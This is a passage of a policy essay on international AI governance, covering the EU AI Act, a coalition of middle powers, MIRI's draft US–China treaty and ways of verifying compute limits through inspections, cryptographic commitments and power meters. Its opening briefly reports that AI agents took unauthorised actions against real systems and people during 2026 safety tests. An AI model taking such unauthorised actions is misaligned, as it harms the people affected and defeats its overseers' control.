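Market rules that apply only when a company sells a model would also do little about a dangerous model that the company uses only in its own research. Models can act dangerously during testing. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised actions against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Nor would market rules prevent dominance, since a company's government could still decide who gets a model that passes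 every test.

### The EU's AI Act as a working case

The EU's AI Act shows how conditional access works. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, try to break its safeguards, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

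Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers under the AI Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which might cost the provider more than the fine. But the Act doesn't require approval before launch, and providers evaluate their own models. A voluntary code of practice generally calls for outside evaluators for the riskiest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

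Researchers disagree about whether the Act changes AI models or only their documentation, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. On one account, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documentation, because keeping two sets of documents costs little. By contrast, the EU's data protection law made companies rebuild the systems that handled the data. On the other account, the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and become the worldwide standard, because making a separate European version would be expensive.

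The second account fits the code's text, but it's hard to show that European rules caused any particular change in a frontier model. Several of these companies published risk frameworks after the Seoul summit, before the Act applied to them, and California now requires similar disclosures. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the safety chapter a very effective way to implement the Act, but doubts that the EU gained enough beyond the Californian law to justify the effort. He also expects companies to enlist the US government as soon as a requirement becomes burdensome.

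Other cases show that governments can change AI products by blocking them. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after it added age checks, clearer privacy notices and a way for users to object to the use of their data. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok over sexualised images of real people. Within days X, which hosts Grok, restricted that kind of image editing for all its users, though British, European and Californian authorities were also pressing it. In both cases the harm was easy to see and the companies could fix it without retraining a model. If a regulator wanted a developer to remove a hidden capability for cyberattacks, the fix would be more expensive and harder to check.

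### Retaliation and defection

Third countries that restrict American AI companies should expect the US government to respond. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU, by contrast, fined X €120 million in December 2025 and kept its digital laws when the US government banned a former European commissioner from entering the country later that month. The difference suggests that size helps, but neither dispute involved anything the US government considered vital to its security.

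Cutting off access to AI would be a stronger form of retaliation. In The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, asks what would happen if the United States did this to a country: "Are your factories going to still run?" The article recommends local data centres and open-weight models as insurance, and members should probably have both before they make any threats.

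Leicht thinks the strong form would fail because members would desert it. He praises the ControlAI and Conjecture plan for being honest about what it would take to influence the superpowers, but considers it a strategy that leaves the coalition no way to back down and gives each member a large reward for leaving. Suppose American tariffs cost each member 1% of GDP. A country that left could recover that money, and if the others succeeded in preventing superintelligence, it would be just as safe as they were. The US government could also negotiate with members one at a time.

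Amadori, who also co-wrote the plan, accepts that the first version doesn't deal with this. He suggests very heavy penalties for leaving, and argues that a government would be hard to tempt if it truly believed superintelligence would at best leave its country at the mercy of the United States. Penalties might hold a coalition together, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join. Few governments now hold the belief Amadori describes, and Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* argues that middle powers underestimate how fast AI is progressing. The coalition might therefore become possible only after a frightening event, when a superpower might already be close enough to its goal to accept enormous losses. Amadori replies that economic measures could still slow the superpower's programme and give members time to prepare military deterrence, which would be far more dangerous than the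 trade agreement they had joined.

The moderate form gives members less reason to leave, because testing costs little and protects their own citizens. A government could defend it to voters as consumer protection, without asking them to sacrifice for the rest of the world.

Pressure can also make its target more self-sufficient. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that American tariffs and export controls came too late to discipline China and that Beijing chose to build its own technology instead. A coalition that cut off chip equipment would give both leaders the same incentive to build their own. The coalition might still gain several years, which could be enough if the leaders used them to negotiate.

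### Withheld products and lost benefits

Companies can also respond by keeping their products out of a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. A company loses little revenue this way if the market is small or the product earns little, and Meta was giving its models away. Companies that depend on subscriptions would find it harder to abandon nearly 30% of the world economy, particularly if a competitor was willing to submit its models to the tests.

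Testing would cause some delay. If evaluators needed two months after an American launch, people in member countries would get each new model two months late, and their banks and grid operators would have to defend their systems with older models in the meantime. Members could avoid most of this delay by testing before the first launch anywhere and accepting each other's results, so that a company took one test instead of twenty. They could also let security agencies use a model before its general release.

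Open-weight models are harder to regulate this way, because a company that publishes one doesn't need access to members' markets. Governments could stop their ministries and cloud companies from running an untested model, but they couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. If governments exempted these models, the rules would mainly affect the American companies that sell access, with much less effect on the Chinese companies that publish their models, and the US government could fairly complain.

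## The case for a settlement led by the United States and China

Supporters of the fifth view would start with the United States and China, the two governments that could order a stop to frontier training. On this view, third countries can draft terms or threaten tariffs, but an agreement will hold only if both governments want it. Third countries should therefore join later, or work on their own problems in the meantime.

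Some people hold this view because they want a very strict agreement and think only the United States and China could enforce it. Others hold it because they doubt that any agreement will limit frontier AI soon, and think third countries waste effort by asking for one.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a detailed draft of a strict international agreement. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which they think could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore puts the United States and China in charge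 of an agreement meant to cover the whole world.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy and the budget, approve inspections of suspicious sites, and appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and monitors training. The council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Each country would also check compliance with its own intelligence services and inspectors, so neither would have to rely on the technical body's word.

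The rules for a new training run depend on how many arithmetic operations it uses.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Developer shows its code and data; an American and a Chinese inspector on site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

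By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using those models but not retrain them heavily. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have 120 days to move them into a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

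### What third countries would gain and give up

Third countries would gain a good deal of security if the agreement worked. Neither the United States nor China could build a superintelligence and use it against them, and their hospitals and schools could keep the AI they already have. Members could also buy chips with a presumption of approval, which is better than what some of them have now. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that since 19 November 2026 the US government has required licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The council's members would pay the technical body's regular budget, so poorer countries wouldn't have to.

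In return, third countries would give up any serious attempt to train a frontier model. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so a developer would reach the ceiling, which is 100 times higher, after about 280,000 processor-hours. European governments may give EFAI 100 million processor-hours a year. If its processors were as fast as H100s, the laboratory could train a model up to the ceiling in about a day.

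Suppliers would face a different loss, because the draft restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, which is how companies like TSMC and ASML stay ahead. Even sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need the council's consensus, so China could stop ASML from selling a machine to Japan, and the United States could stop a sale to China.

Countries would find it hard to stay out of the agreement. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and could impose sanctions on a country that worked towards superintelligence. If sanctions failed, they could disrupt the work by other means. Scher and colleagues nevertheless accept that countries with large economies or armed forces will join only if the terms suit them. They expect the council to admit states that have "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". In the meantime,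 it could invite selected members to join its discussions without voting. All members would send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict, though either the United States or China could veto its decisions.

The Netherlands and South Korea would have a strong claim to a seat because they control chokepoints. Taiwan has a stronger claim, but China would be very unlikely to accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan hasn't joined the treaty, but it considers the treaty's principles binding and admits inspectors through an arrangement with the United States. A similar position would probably protect the agreement. But the council could cap chip production, and Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip, would have no vote on the cap.

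### Leicht's case for national interests

Leicht doubts that third countries can influence frontier development at all. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that AI safety advocates treat other countries mainly as a means of changing what happens in the United States and China. He argues that this approach worked best when it drew little political attention. Officials could write market rules quietly, and by the time politicians noticed, companies had built their compliance systems around the rules and they were hard to undo. Now that AI is a major political issue, the US government notices such rules immediately.

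He also thinks the approach backfires. American opponents of regulation can dismiss safety rules as a European import, and advocates lose influence at home when they ask a government to use its limited bargaining power on a global mission. He would rather they help their own countries prepare for AI that foreigners will build anyway.

Leicht expects criminals to target rich countries whose governments are slow to adopt defences. If the US government becomes worried about misuse, it might regulate the models. He argues that the EU can't do that effectively, so a worried EU would have to pay for better defences, which would also help other countries. He sees a similar difference in the labour market, where the United States could tax American AI companies and support the workers they displace, while a middle power might lose both the jobs and the tax revenue. He adds that some frightened countries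 might start wars or cut off chip supplies in desperation. A middle power that got stronger by following its own interests might eventually be able to affect AI development.

Events since then have supported Leicht's claim that the US government won't let other countries dictate its AI policy. On 19 November, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He seems to object more to other countries setting limits on AI than to the limits themselves.

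### When national interest calls for an agreement

Leicht's critics can accept that governments should follow their own interests and still conclude that governments should press for an agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that governments spend heavily to prevent much less likely disasters. They add that a halt would reduce the risks of mass unemployment and war, so a government could support one without believing that AI might take over.

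Even a very small contribution could be worthwhile. Suppose a country of 40 million people believes AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If a diplomatic campaign lowered that chance by one in a million, it would save 40 of the country's citizens in expectation. At a cost of $10 million, that is $250,000 per life, less than the cost per life saved of many safety rules that rich countries already enforce. The calculation doesn't count anyone abroad, so it is an argument from narrow national interest.

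Leicht mentions this reply in a footnote, and answers that nobody has had much success persuading politicians of it. That doesn't show the argument is wrong. His claim that campaigns backfire is a more serious problem for it, since a campaign that made the US government more hostile to safety rules could raise the risk. Nobody can measure an effect of one in a million, so whether a campaign raises or lowers the risk matters more than by how much.

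Leicht's point about scarce resources also applies better to advocates than to governments. A small charity with ten researchers may have to choose between cyber defence and treaties. Norway can fund cyber defence from one ministry's budget while its diplomats work on an agreement. Norway has limited goodwill in Washington, but a request for incident reports would use much less of it than an embargo would. Better defences would also do little for Norway if superintelligence were as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe.

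### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent mostly political and foreign policy officials, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The talks drifted into politics and trade. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

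MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. None of these organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. After Trump visited Beijing in May, both governments said they would start a dialogue.

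The United States and China held their first round of AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, the Chinese commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round in November.

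They left open what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether it would cover a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle such questions in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天, lists a shared classification of risks and deadlines for each side to report an incident, with consequences for missing them. Bessent had looser expectations and spoke of exchanging best practices for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

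Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI take major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but there is no known way to verify it. Trump gave no details of his joint guardrails. United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

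So far the two governments have agreed to warn each other about accidents, but neither has accepted a limit on training. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the dialogue to aim for one. They want experts to compare tests and safeguards without bargaining, because a demand for concessions could end the talks. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, see transparency and confidence-building as early steps toward the full agreement they propose.

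Third countries had no part in the September round or the agreements between the presidents. The 玉渊谭天 commentary calls for more countries to have a say, and MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks could later grow into a wider network of technical officials, though one without powers to regulate. American decisions about China were already affecting third countries. The November licensing rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in places like Malaysia. Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he did this, Malaysia could lose both American and Chinese investment.

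### Does it help to have only two parties?

Bargaining usually gets harder as more governments have to agree. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a clause, independently of the others. Two governments will both accept it 90% of the time, but twenty will all accept it only 36% of the time. Two parties can also revise an agreement quickly, which matters because developers need fewer operations every year to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number falls about threefold a year, so a fixed ceiling on operations would soon be too high.

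But these odds assume that the two leaders are as easy to satisfy as anyone else, when they are probably the hardest. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, the United States asked for seven, and they never agreed on a number (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Daley points out that a country might also refuse monitoring because it expects its lead in AI to become permanent. Leaving out the other eighteen governments does not solve that problem.

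A deal between two countries also can't cover every place where a frontier model could be trained. If ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia are as fast as H100s and run at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about a month. A deal that limited training only in the United States and China would allow this. The two governments could apply the limits to their companies abroad, but a Malaysian company could still do the training, and inspectors would need Malaysia's permission to enter the data center.

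Tracking new chips would take even more cooperation. Scher and colleagues would start with high-bandwidth memory, processor fabrication and lithography machines, whose main suppliers are in South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. The United States can put pressure on all three countries, as its export controls have shown, but inspectors would still have to work inside their factories for years. So even if the United States and China could negotiate an agreement alone, they would probably need other countries to operate it.

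### Rule by two

A settlement between the United States and China could also give them joint dominance. At present, a country that can't get American models or chips can try China. Under the institute's draft, the two would act together, and a country that rejected their terms would have no other major supplier. No single state would dominate, but that country would be no freer to refuse than if one did.

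The requirement for consensus gives other countries some protection, because the council couldn't formally act against a country that either leader wanted to defend. But it also lets either leader block a country that needs permission. If Japan wanted to train a mid-sized model for its hospitals, a Chinese inspector could withhold approval over a fishing dispute, because the article on training doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. The council could also invoke safety to keep out new members, since each would gain a veto and slow later decisions. The small-numbers argument would then become a permanent reason to exclude other countries.

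Scher and colleagues can reply that a race is worse, since the winner might rule alone, and that a halt would at least keep the United States and China from extending their lead. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and both countries really stop. It is much weaker for a looser deal in which the two countries agree on which foreign buyers are safe but keep developing AI themselves.

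A smaller episode shows how the leaders' dealings can hurt other countries even without any such plan. After the Beijing summit in May, the US Commerce Department reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies. Yadav and Heyes of ORF Middle East, a think tank, note that India, the Gulf states and several South-East Asian countries had aligned their AI plans with American policy because they expected better access than China would get. These countries could reasonably ask what they had gained by doing so. Chinese companies then ordered few of the chips, so the material loss was probably small, but Washington had shown that it could change the value of its partners' concessions by making a deal with Beijing.

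Third countries could ask for specific protections before joining a settlement, ideally while the leaders are still writing the text. Elected members could sit on the council with votes but no vetoes, which would add other voices without letting any one of them block a decision. A training run could go ahead after, say, sixty days unless the technical body had found a danger, so that an inspector couldn't delay it indefinitely. Mexico, Sweden and others won the Non-Proliferation Treaty's disarmament article while that treaty was still being negotiated, although they had to accept the rest of the bargain to get it.

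## Would verification by a third party work and be accepted?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would need a way to check that the other was complying. A third country could help only if it could detect cheating without exposing secrets and both governments believed its results.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025), gives the most detailed account of possible methods. Verification is difficult mainly because the facts that would prove a country's compliance are often the ones it most wants to hide. An inspector who could read everything in a data centre could tell whether its owner was training a banned model, but could also steal the permitted ones.

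### How a check would work

Suppose the two countries agreed not to train any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the US government wanted to check a Chinese data centre. Under one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the check would go roughly like this:

1. China declares its data centres and the chips in them. American officials compare the list with satellite images, electricity use and whatever their intelligence services know.
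2. Inspectors visit each declared site to confirm that the chips and cables match the declaration. Sensors then watch for tampering. Inspectors come back when the operator replaces equipment, at random, or when the US government challenges something.
3. A narrow-purpose device on the network cables turns the data passing through into short strings of characters, known as cryptographic commitments. The Americans get the strings and the operator keeps the data. Nobody can work out the data from a string, but altered data would no longer match it.
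4. The US government chooses which strings to check. Because it chooses after receiving them, the operator can't prepare false records only for the work it expects the Americans to examine.
5. The operator sends the matching data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre. Computers there confirm that the data fit the strings, repeat parts of the training, and run tests that the Americans have supplied. Neither government sees the other's material.
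6. Both governments receive the result, and the neutral data centre deletes the data.

Chinese officials would check American data centres in the same way. Each operator would have to keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and the successive versions of the model. A checker could then start from one saved version, repeat the next few training steps, and see whether they produced the next saved version. Small differences might come from the hardware, but large ones would mean the operator's record was false.

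Verifiers could check a random sample of a data centre's records instead of all of them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it, however large the data centre was. An operator who misreported only one record in a million would almost certainly escape detection. But training a frontier model takes a large share of a data centre's work, so it would be hard to hide in so few records.

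If inspectors check only after training, a banned model may already exist. Governments could instead lock the chips until an inspector approved the training plan, but the inspector could then delay permitted work. Checks during training would have to be fast and automatic, and they might expose the inspectors' secret tests if they ran on the operator's own machines.

If software cannot settle a dispute, Harack and colleagues suggest that a human assessor could examine selected data inside the neutral data centre and report only whether it complied. Because the assessor would remember the data, they might have to stay out of government and AI company jobs for some years afterwards. A citizen of a third country would be an obvious choice, though that country would have to find people willing to accept these terms.

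The scheme can't by itself verify work in which an AI uses outside tools such as the internet, because the AI could send or receive data through them. This gap has become more important since 2025 because many AI agents now work this way. The scheme is therefore better suited to checking how companies train models than how people use them.

### Which agreements governments could verify

Harack and colleagues compare what governments could verify in 2025 with what they might be able to verify after five years of serious effort.

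| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years' work |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

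Verification would therefore be easiest for the members of a joint frontier project, because they could watch their own laboratory. The agreement that would matter most to the United States and China would set detailed rules for what happens in each other's data centres, but nobody could verify such an agreement in 2025. Weapons are the hardest to verify because they move around, and an army that let inspectors monitor its drones might reveal where they were. The agreement on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen falls into this last category.

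Verification would work for data centres only if governments pay for its development. Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop the network devices in as little as several months, but new security features inside the chips would take years to design and more years to come into wide use. They warn that without political will, AI computation will stay largely unverifiable. Their estimate is cautious in some respects, because they assume that developers will learn to spread training over many small data centres and that algorithms will improve quickly.

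Simpler checks are possible sooner. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it needs many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre is switched off, but it is harder to confirm that a working one is running a hospital's software and not training a banned model.

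Better verification therefore matters for continued AI progress as well as for safety. With today's methods, governments that distrusted each other could reliably verify little more than a shutdown, whereas the full scheme would let them keep most data centres running. Third countries that want the benefits of AI have a good reason to help fund verification research, even if they doubt that an agreement is near.

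### What the technical work of 2026 adds

One problem with step 3 is that the operator would worry that the monitoring device was copying secrets, and the inspectors would worry that the operator had rigged it. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway with no processor that both sides have to trust. Glass splitters on the cables give each side its own copy of the light signals, so each can confirm that the device is working correctly but can't interfere with it. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can hide a message in them.

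Nobody has built the gateway yet, though its designers think a small team could produce a demonstration in a few months. An operator could still send hidden information through it, because a chatbot can often give several equally good answers and the choice between them can encode data. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could secretly send out about 40 megabits per second, enough to copy a very large model in less than three days. Checkers could prevent most of this if they could reproduce the chatbot's answers exactly, which developers are getting better at. The scheme also requires physical monitoring to make sure no other connection leaves the building.

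Inspectors could also measure a data centre's electricity use with a meter the operator doesn't control. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows why this is weak evidence on its own. The energy a calculation takes depends on the chip's voltage, the type of number and even the values of the numbers. An operator could do its declared work as efficiently as possible and use the energy it saved for hidden work, and the total would look normal.

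Kimpson and colleagues found that inspectors who measured only the power use of Nvidia's A100 chips couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a simpler number format that runs faster. This is a theoretical worst case, but a schedule designed to avoid detection could still hide at least 41%. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work and restrict how the chips ran, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

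This is a big improvement, but 5.9% of the computing in a data centre with 100,000 chips is still the output of 5,900 chips. If they were H100s, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 200 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft agreement. Inspectors would therefore want to monitor both the power meter and the network gateway, since an operator would have to fool both at the same time.

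None of this helps with undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three jobs: monitoring known sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden sites. It argues that finding hidden sites will become impossible first as developers need less compute to break an agreement. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A slightly smaller site could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four months. Under the draft agreement, owners would have to declare any group of more than 16 H100s, but satellites cannot find groups that small.

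Records of chip sales help, but they are incomplete. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China. At 10,000 chips per site, those alone would fill 66 sites, all of which could be missing from a declaration that looked honest.

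Third countries could do more to help track AI chips than to close the other gaps in verification. If the companies in Taiwan and South Korea that make chips and memory let inspectors track every new chip, governments would only have to search for the old ones. Countries that import chips could start practising verification now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using checks on American exports, such as video inspections of foreign data centres, to test methods for a later treaty. Malaysia or Singapore could offer to host these inspections in return for easier export licences, and would gain experience that few other governments have.

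### What a third party adds: an illustrative model

A simple model shows when it matters who does the inspecting. The numbers are invented, so they illustrate the logic and don't estimate anything.

Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 3, a race at 1, and undetected cheating while the other side complies at 4. If inspectors detect cheating or wrongly accuse an honest government, the agreement collapses and both sides race. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors detect cheating, and *f* the chance of a false accusation.

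Let *f* be the chance that inspectors raise a false alarm about an honest government, and *d* the chance that they catch a cheat. An honest government can expect 3(1 − *f*) + *f*, or 3 − 2*f*. A cheat can expect 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. Honesty is therefore the better choice when *d* is greater than (1 + 2*f*)/3. If inspectors raise a false alarm 10% of the time, they have to catch cheats more than 40% of the time.

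Inspection also exposes secrets, which harms a government whether or not it cheats. The government will sign only if an honest agreement is still better for it than racing, so this harm must be below 2 − 2*f*. With the same rate of false alarms, the limit is 1.8. The table compares three ways of checking.

| Who checks | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost in secrets | Value of honesty | Value of cheating | Result |
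|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side, from outside | 0.3 | 0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | No deal, because cheating pays |
| The rival's inspectors | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.1 | No deal, because racing is worth 1 |
| Neutral inspectors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | Deal |

Neutral inspectors are worse at catching cheating than a rival's inspectors, but only they make a deal possible, because both governments can accept the risk of letting them in.

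The result depends on the inspectors being fair and careful, so a country on good terms with both sides still needs competent staff. If inspectors covered up more than one violation in five to protect a friendly government, that government's chance of being caught would fall below 40% and it would do better to cheat. If they raised false alarms 30% of the time, they would have to catch more than 53% of cheats, and catching half would no longer be enough.

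The gain from cheating matters even more. If a government thought that secretly building superintelligence was worth 10, inspectors would have to catch cheats more than 80% of the time. So people who expect superintelligence to determine who rules the world should be the hardest to satisfy with modest inspections.

Better technology might also make neutral inspectors less important. If devices like the gateway reduced the burden of admitting a rival's inspectors from 2.0 to 0.5, the two governments could inspect each other and catch more cheating. They would still need a neutral place to run the final checks, because neither would want to send its data to a building the other could seize. In the Oxford scheme, both governments inspect the neutral data centre and control what goes in and out, so the host country mostly just provides the site.

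### Who inspects under existing treaties

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre analysed a database of 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the inspectors into those who work for the parties, for an organisation that the treaty creates, or for an organisation that already exists.

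Multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties, which nearly always use the parties' own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two countries can manage their own visits, but hundreds of countries can't easily all inspect each other. Findings from neutral inspectors are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

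The sample is small, and the analysis came out of a two-day research event. The percentages also seem to be shares of verification methods rather than treaties, since 4.9% can't be a share of 33 or fewer treaties. A treaty with many kinds of inspection would then be counted many times. The sample also leaves out agreements that failed because the two sides couldn't agree on inspectors, which are the cases where a third party might have helped most.

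Even so, the pattern suggests that the United States and China would probably want to inspect each other. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Trump's wish for guardrails set by "the two of us" fits this tradition. But an AI inspector with the wrong kind of access could steal the model, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk could check for banned missiles without learning how to build one.

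Chinese officials, however, might find an international institution's inspectors more familiar than American ones. China has never had an arms control treaty with the United States that provides for mutual inspections, but it does admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and from the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. A joint agency would be a compromise between inspection by an institution and inspection by a rival. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, created one in 1991 that sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites.

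For a deal that also covers other countries, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international organisation that would monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They want unusual readings to trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally. Automatic inspections would be even more useful when the suspect is itself a great power.

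A third-party verification body would be difficult to staff. Inspectors at existing agencies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A third country that seconded its own experts could cover part of the difference, but a government that paid the inspectors might also seem to control them.

Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. They note that an inspecting government usually prefers to do the inspecting itself, because it gets better information, while an inspected government prefers an intermediary that can withhold some of what it learns. Each government would both inspect and be inspected, so it might want an institution to carry out inspections at home and its own inspectors to carry them out abroad.

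### Three nuclear precedents

Third countries have tried to help nuclear rivals verify agreements before, with mixed success. Their most successful project began in 1976, when the disarmament committee in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to create the Group of Scientific Experts. Its task was to work out how countries could detect underground nuclear tests by sharing earthquake data. Seismologists from both blocs and from neutral countries took part, and a Swede, Ola Dahlman, chaired the group from 1982 to 1996.

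The group worked for almost eighteen years before governments began to negotiate a full test ban in Geneva in 1994. In that time it designed a worldwide network and organised large trials in 1984 and 1991. A third trial started in 1995, with its data centre in Virginia. Negotiators could therefore adapt a verification system that scientists had already tested. They finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

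The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network has 337 planned facilities, most of which are working, and a permanent data centre in Vienna. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Its staff send data and analysis to every member state, but each government decides for itself whether an explosion broke the treaty. Governments can accept the staff more easily because the staff never have to accuse a state of a violation.

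But the treaty has still not entered into force. The United States and China signed it in 1996 but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued that the network might miss small tests. Good third-party verification evidently doesn't guarantee that the leading states will accept a limit. AI is also harder to monitor than explosions. An underground test sends seismic waves to stations in other countries, while a data centre can train a model without sending any comparable signal abroad.

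The Six-Nation Initiative was more ambitious but achieved less. In 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania appealed to the nuclear powers to halt their arms race. After the Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985, the six offered to help monitor a joint moratorium. At a meeting in Ixtapa, Mexico, in August 1986, they proposed sending experts to work with the Americans and Soviets at the test sites and monitoring from stations in their own countries.

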